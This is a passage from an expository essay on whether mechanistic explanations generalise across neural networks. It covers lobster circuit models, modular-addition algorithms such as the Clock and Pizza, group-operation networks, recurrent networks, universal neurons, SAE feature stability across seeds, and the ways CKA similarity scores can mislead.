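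An account that gives only the wiring covers all 20 million circuits, including the 80% that fail even the loose test, so it cannot explain why the others work. A full list of strengths covers only one circuit. The most useful finding is between these two in generality. Most synapses could take any strength the researchers tried, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, but the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed the strict test. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. Studying a single circuit could not have shown that its strength matters and that most of the others, taken one at a time, don't.

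These were simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real nervous systems vary so much. Later experiments support at least part of the claim that they do. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold differences between animals in many of the properties that matter for the rhythm. In more recent simulations, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the circuit tolerates changes to its synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves, which suggests that differences in the neurons matter more.

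Marder also describes experiments that exposed crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes. Under extreme ones, their rhythms broke down, revealing differences between animals that normal conditions had hidden. Comparisons between language models could miss differences in the same way. If two models pass every ablation test on simple sentences about Mary and John, they count as having the same mechanism, but they may still fail in different ways on prompts that neither handles well.

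## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out in full

Nobody knows the true mechanism behind most of what a language model does, so researchers can't check a comparison between two models against a known answer. This is less of a problem for small networks trained on a single mathematical task, because researchers can run every possible input and read every weight. They can check both how closely an explanation fits one network and how many other networks it covers. Researchers have still disagreed, sometimes about the same networks.

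### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those pairs and only much later began to get the others right. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking.

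The algorithm they found in its weights treats numbers as angles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

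cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle for one step. On the clock, the correct answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score cos 30°, or about 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network gets round this by running the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. If each step is 150° instead of 30°, the answer 1 still scores 1, but 0 and 2 now score −0.87. Over both frequencies, 1 gets a total of 2, its neighbours get 0, and the closest rivals, 3 and 11, get 1.

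The trained network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five seriously harmed performance, while removing all the other frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Few accounts of any network fit this well, although the other 79 neurons still lack a good formula.

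Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks from different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The account "turn the numbers into angles, add them and compare" therefore covers all five networks, while an account that lists the frequencies covers only one. Every run had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the general algorithm took over at different times.

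### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the network led it to learn a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both learned to add modulo 59, but the standard one used the algorithm just described, which they call the Clock, while the other used one they call the Pizza.

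The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies 15° clockwise from the top, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre, and 6 + 7 also gives 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are nearly opposite, and the network has to use several circles to get those right.

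The two algorithms give slightly different scores to each answer:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza formula has an extra factor that shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. With a threshold of 70%, a count of the networks that the Clock covers would have included this one, even though the Clock is the wrong account of it.

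Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers partway between the two designs. Those with mostly learned attention tended towards the Clock, and those with mostly fixed attention towards the Pizza. Wider networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a higher level of learned attention, and some networks may have used both algorithms at once. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as both accounts require. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work. The two best-known accounts of modular addition therefore together described a minority of the networks they trained.

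### One algorithm for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure. The proposed procedure is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone solve a problem modulo 12 by solving it modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

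When the modulus is a prime such as 59 or 113, the network has no smaller factors to use. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, so it rules out some candidates and leaves others. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset. Different frequencies rule out different candidates, and the right answer is the one left by all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a compatible description of two-layer networks, in which they take a majority vote across frequencies.

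The abstract account makes a prediction that could have failed, which is that networks need few frequencies even when the modulus n is large. If a network picks m frequencies at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, eight frequencies are enough for n = 113, though fewer may also work, and doubling n adds only about one more. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. Replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers preserved accuracy in a large share of the training set-ups. In deeper transformers, though, the fits had to allow a second kind of wave after the first layer.

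This account is broader, and it still predicts roughly how many frequencies a new network will have. But it covers both designs because it leaves out how each one combines the two inputs, which is what Zhong and colleagues were describing. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their account to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They also don't know why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies instead of a handful.

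Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They downloaded one trained network of each type from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed a disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle, whereas the Clock should have produced a ring. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the distributions of neurons were also nearly the same under fixed and learned attention, differing by about 0.02 on a measure where 0 means identical. Both differed by about 0.1 from those in a simpler network without attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

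That is persuasive about the first layer, but I would not treat it as the end of the matter.

When Zhong and colleagues cut their two networks down to a single circle, the one with fixed attention got every sum wrong when the inputs were certain distances apart, while the other's accuracy did not depend on distance. An account that treats the networks as identical would not predict this difference.

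Knowing the algorithm that several networks share can still leave out something people care about, such as which network would best survive damage. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into changes of weight. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same angle-based algorithm. Under a standard rule, the networks concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out networks coped better with losing random neurons, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

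Other apparent differences came from faults in the analysis. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different, messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once researchers order the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain. The trigonometric account also extends to a very different kind of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures.

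### Three accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues looked for a single algorithm that would work for every finite group.

Their proposal gives each element g a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and gives each candidate c the score

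tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in 56 networks, trained on seven groups with two architectures and four seeds for each combination. The choice of representations looked much more arbitrary. Across 50 seeds trained on S₅, most networks used two representations, but some used more. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, and they tended to, but with many exceptions. The researchers therefore concluded that the results supported weak but not strong universality.

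The algorithm also appeared to fit the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The fit was weaker in the middle of the network, where the matrix for the combined element explained only 11.3% of the variance in the larger group of neurons, and another 12.1% matched nothing in the algorithm. They guessed that this unmatched part was a by-product of multiplying matrices with ReLUs.

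In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values before the ReLU, and that these values sorted the rearrangements into cosets. A typical coset here is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in one particular place to another particular place.

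Consider a neuron that tests whether two rearrangements, done in turn, move an object from place 5 to place 1. That happens only if the first moves it from place 5 to some place in between, and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 1. The neuron receives one number for where the first rearrangement sends the object, and another for where the second takes its object from:

| Place in between | From the first rearrangement | From the second |
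|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel if the places match. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative, and since the neuron fires only when the sum is positive, the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and the results of all 25 tests identify any rearrangement of five objects. This description involves no matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations diverged, and conclude that it is very hard to be confident about such work even in so simple a setting.

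Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete and proposed one that combines them. Their account uses ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that each matrix of a representation only rearranges. For example, the five arrows from the centre of a four-dimensional pyramid to its corners can form a ρ-set. One can describe a rearrangement of the arrows by its matrix, as in the account of Chughtai and colleagues, or by where each arrow ends up, which gives the cosets. Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into compact proofs, as in the method of Gross and colleagues.

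In early 2023, the representation account covered 56 networks and had passed ablation tests. A score based on breadth would have ranked it among the highest in the field, even though it still lacked a proper description of what the neurons were doing. Testing it the same way on another fifty seeds would have raised the count without exposing this gap, which researchers found by looking more closely at individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues now conjecture that coset circuits, exact or approximate, will appear for every group. They have evidence from modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues' evidence on rearrangements, but they have not tested the groups in between.

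### Thousands of recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have been asking a similar question about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activity back in at each step. These networks take little compute to train, so researchers can compare many of them.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) compared networks of different designs on three tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity varied a lot with the architecture and the type of neuron, but their fixed points varied far less. A fixed point is a state in which a network would stay if nothing disturbed it, and a network can hold a memory by settling into one of several. The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, but the vast majority had the same number on each task.

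Later work makes the shared part look less secure. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings, although they fell into a handful of classes. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers penalized each new network for activity that resembled that of earlier ones. The resulting networks did the tasks without relying on fixed points, by keeping information in constantly changing patterns of activity, and some did better in difficult new conditions. So the tasks don't require fixed points, which are common because ordinary training favours them. An explanation based on fixed points could cover thousands of normally trained networks but fail on one trained differently.

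In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) tried to find out what makes networks' solutions similar. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including remembering a value across a delay and tracking position from movements. They compared the networks' weights, how their activity changed over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

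| What the researchers increased | Activity over time | Behaviour on longer sequences | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | more alike | more alike | less alike |
| How far training reshapes the network's features | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Size of the network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Pressure towards sparse or simple weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

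The result for size is encouraging for the search for shared mechanisms in large models, but Huang and Rajan had to control for another effect to isolate it. Larger networks normally change their starting features less during training, so they held the amount of change constant. The second row is more of a warning, because those networks became more alike internally but behaved less alike on unfamiliar input. The researchers suspect that these networks had overfitted to the training task.

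These factors also let people raise a breadth score without explaining anything better. A researcher who tests an account only on wide networks with sparse weights will probably find that it covers more of them. Huang and Rajan sensibly recommend such choices to anyone looking for what networks have in common, but a count of networks would then have to come with a description of their training.

### Arithmetic in language models

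Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models also use angles to add, like networks trained only on arithmetic, even though they learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, a spiral that records the number's size along its length and circles round as the number increases.

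They tested this by fitting a helix to the model's activations and substituting the fitted values for the real ones. The helix worked better than a standard statistical summary of the activations, even for numbers left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer affected the answers, which suggests that a helix isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The substitution results also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the helix was not enough for some other tasks involving numbers, so these models must represent something about numbers that it leaves out.

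*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes the same ability as a "bag of heuristics". On this account, the model adds using many separate neurons rather than a single procedure. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in a sum and makes the answers that fit the pattern more likely, and the right answer gets the most support. The paper classifies one neuron in layer 30, for instance, partly by whether the result is between 4 and 6. The numbers this neuron promotes most include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 349, which shows how untidy individual heuristics can be. This catalogue describes neurons that the helix account leaves out, but it does less to explain why a model ended up with those patterns and not others.

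The accounts may be compatible. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with neurons for the other final digits it forms a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which, judging from the small networks, would suggest addition modulo 12. The addition uses waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. Across all the tasks they tried, 28 neurons in one layer perform the addition, in separate clusters for each period.

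That finding partly supports generalizing from the small networks. Work on them led researchers to look for numbers represented as angles and neurons grouped by frequency, and they found both. But someone who assumed that the whole algorithm carried over, with its period equal to the modulus, would have predicted the wrong sum for August. Feucht and colleagues found that their mechanism covers a considerable range of tasks, but they studied only one model, so their work doesn't show whether another language model would do the same calculation with the same periods.

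## Whether features recur across models

To learn whether another language model does addition the way Llama 3.1 8B does, researchers would have to repeat the whole analysis on it. Checking first whether the two models represent the same things takes less work. Researchers have compared models by single neurons, then by the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find, then by whole activation spaces. The reported similarity rises from about one neuron in a hundred to scores above 0.8, partly because the later comparisons use easier tests.

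### Neurons shared between seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the copies and recorded each MLP neuron's activity at each token. For every neuron in one copy, they then found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

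With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. To allow for this, the researchers also mixed the neurons in each layer together at random and found the best correlation with any of the mixtures. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the neurons, so a neuron has a real counterpart only if another neuron matches it much better than a mixture does. The score for neuron i, its excess correlation, is

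ϱᵢ = averageₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ′(i, j) ]

Here m runs over the other four copies, ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of copy m, and ρ′(i, j) is its correlation with mixture j. A neuron whose correlation averages 0.9 with its best matches and 0.3 with the best mixtures scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

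Only about 1.3% of the neurons in a copy of GPT-2 medium passed (1,253 of 98,304). The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small, which surprised the researchers. They had chosen the most favourable conditions they could, since changing the seed is probably the smallest possible change to a model. Models that differ in size or training data should share even fewer neurons.

The universal neurons are usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. One neuron makes the numbers from 1700 to 2050 less likely as the next token, and a few effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. These neurons are inactive most of the time but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that represents a single thing.

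Gurnee and colleagues measured only how often a single neuron has the same role in several networks. The low percentage they found does not show that models trained from different seeds learn different features, because a neuron is often not a feature. Two copies of GPT-2 could both represent medical text as a direction spread over hundreds of neurons without any two neurons matching.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when such neurons form by examining five copies of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% at the first checkpoint and 5.71% at the last, so most had appeared by the first checkpoint. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

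These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each neuron against one other copy at a time instead of averaging over four. The percentages also depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons passed at 0.4, almost five times the 2.41% that passed at 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues found that setting the outputs of the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer, while ablating other neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. But they describe the comparison as ablating all the non-universal neurons, or about 94% of the total. GPT-2 small is unlikely to predict almost as well after losing that many MLP neurons, since Wang and colleagues found that it cannot pick the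 right name without the MLPs after the first layer. The comparison group was presumably much smaller, and without its size we can't tell how much more a universal neuron matters than an ordinary one. Gurnee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that universal neurons matter more, since the ones they found tended to have large weights even though training penalized large weights.

### How researchers match SAE features

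SAEs are supposed to get round the problem that neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common type rewrites an activation x as

x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a row of E, its encoder vector, which detects the feature, and a column of D, its decoder vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The features come in no particular order, so feature 500 in one SAE has no special connection to feature 500 in another.

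If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can match their features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They can pair each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the two methods give nearly the same matches.

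In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. In larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

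Some of the unmatched features look sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Another language model, given only that description, was 86.5% accurate at telling which passages activated the feature. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature in the second SAE that responded to something else, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

Both SAEs were trained on the activations of the same model, so this disagreement comes entirely from the measuring tool. This complicates counting how many models an account covers, because an account that names the features of one SAE may not even apply to the same model after someone retrains the SAE.

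SAEs can also produce false agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's good results probably depended on the shared seed.

### Stable and unstable features

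In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. This proportion averaged about 0.75. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

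About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, but the proportions changed with the design of the SAE:

| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

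The model is the same in every row. Just switching from TopK to the older ReLU design raised the share of stable features from 52% to 81%, but made the reconstruction less accurate. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tend to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

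As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost none of the features recurred across SAE seeds, yet many still received descriptions that scored well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a convincing description is.

Many unstable features may be different blends of the same underlying features, an ambiguity Joshi and colleagues also noted in autoencoders. The individual features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the unstable features of different SAEs occupied the same region of activation space. The main directions of that region in one SAE accounted for the other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own main directions did.

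Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The features the SAEs learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide a plane. The researchers accept that this is one possible cause of instability and may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

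If they are right, two people could compare the same pair of SAEs and disagree about whether the two match, because one looked for individual features and the other for the regions that the features span. As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. This SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well.

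### Comparing different language models

Cosine similarity does not work between models of different sizes, since their activations have different numbers of dimensions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through two models with the same tokenizer and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

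They then used two measures that ignore rotations to test whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the directions in each space along which the paired features correlate most strongly, then averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features within each model. For example, if the features for Monday and Tuesday are close together in one model and far from the feature for anger, RSA tests whether the same is true in the other.

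A middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and one of Gemma-2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. So the main directions line up well, but the distances between features agree only loosely. Groups of related features often scored highly too. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. In two Gemma models, though, the score for features about countries was not clearly better than chance.

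Lan and colleagues' high scores reflect only how features with good partners are arranged, so they are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most features were not shared even within a single model. Lan and colleagues discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. They also say that a notable fraction of features are peculiar to one SAE.

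Neither study separates differences between models from differences between SAEs trained on the same model. If two SAEs trained on one model share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between SAEs trained on different models would be almost no evidence that the models differ. Researchers would need to train several SAEs on each model, then compare the overlap between models with the overlap within each.

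Researchers could also train a single dictionary of features on several models together. Lan and colleagues mention two designs, crosscoders and universal SAEs, for finding individual features shared across models. Joint training avoids having to match features between separately trained dictionaries. However, a joint dictionary also starts from random weights, so its features could still change from one training run to the next.

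### A rotation between seeds

Two seeds could also represent the same features in different directions, since nothing ties the axes of one model's residual stream to another's. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this by training an SAE on one seed of Pythia-70M and applying it to the activations of others. In most layers the reconstruction was worse than simply guessing the average activation every time. McCann then looked for the rotation R that best maps the second seed's activations onto the first's:

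R = argmin_O ‖A₂O − A₁‖

A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations on the same text, and O ranges over the matrices that preserve lengths and angles. After this one correction, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other seeds. McCann concludes that seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, and that the rotation is indistinguishable from a random one.

If this is right, one matrix multiplication would be enough to translate a description in terms of features from one seed to another. But good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero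 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which still leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any correction, SAEs trained on models with different seeds had closely matching decoder vectors in the middle layers, with an average best similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation, SAEs that had learned each model's own features should match little better than chance. The SAEs may have matched because they all started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, much as Paulo and Belrose suspect of Gemma Scope. Retraining each SAE from a different seed would test this.

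In a forum post summarizing the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks readers to scrutinize the claims that the rotation is a uniformly random draw and that a model's axes also rotate during training. In Pythia, the second claim rests on one layer of one model at two checkpoints. McCann also wants the work repeated on models with more than ten billion parameters, and says the account would be false if the rotation did not improve on direct transfer there. The post recommends rotating steering vectors before using them on another seed, but lists the benefit of doing so among its predictions. For now, the rotation is a promising lead that is easy to check.

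### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Some researchers expect agreement to extend well beyond models that differ only in their random seed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different architectures, objectives and training data represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both depend on facts about dogs, so a good enough model of images or text should capture the same structure. Lan and colleagues summarize evidence that vision and language models' representations become more alike as the models gain parameters and their training improves.

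A less ambitious explanation for similarity between language models is that they learn from much the same text. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite research identifying overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. They also question whether similar representations imply similar reasoning. Two models could represent the same facts but use them differently. Their features would then recur, but a mechanistic account of one would not cover the other.

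### How CKA works and how it misleads

Usama and Chang rely mainly on centered kernel alignment (CKA), currently the standard measure of similarity between whole activation spaces. The researcher runs the same n inputs through two models and puts the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

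where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is high when inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, does not change if someone rotates or rescales either space, and works for models of different widths.

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what determines the models' answers. Suppose two models each store two numbers per prompt, for four prompts. One number records whether the prompt is a question or a statement, and the other records whether the model will answer yes (1) or no (−1).

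| Prompt | Model A, type | Model A, answer | Model B, type | Model B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | −10 | −1 |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | −10 | 1 |

The models agree on half the prompts, no more than expected by chance. Yet their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999, because the type of prompt varies much more than the answer. CKA computed on the answer columns alone would be 0.

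This formula also inflates scores when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Two tables of independent random noise, each with n rows (one per input) and p columns, score about p/(p + n). Gemma-2 9B, one of the models Usama and Chang studied, has activations 3,584 numbers wide, so pure noise of that width would score about 0.82 on 800 inputs and 0.95 on 200. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Usama and Chang acknowledge this sensitivity and cite evidence that the statistics of the inputs can also inflate CKA, and that CKA can respond to changes that make no difference to what a network does.

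### Sixteen models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning to 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct, and treated this as the point of decision. Across 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before that point and 0.274 in the layers after it.

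They conclude that models encode their input in similar ways but produce their answers differently. If so, an explanation of how one model encodes a prompt should cover many others, while an explanation of how it produces an answer may cover only that model. The pattern is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it.

The main difficulty comes from Usama and Chang's own control, in which untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The figure of 0.875 before the decision therefore cannot by itself show that training made the models more alike, since untrained models score almost as high. This is not just a fault of CKA, because untrained models also agreed more, by 0.592 to 0.435, on how often each problem's nearest neighbours in one model were its nearest neighbours in the other. Usama and Chang infer that the transformer design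 makes models similar at first and that training then makes them less similar, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis suggests.

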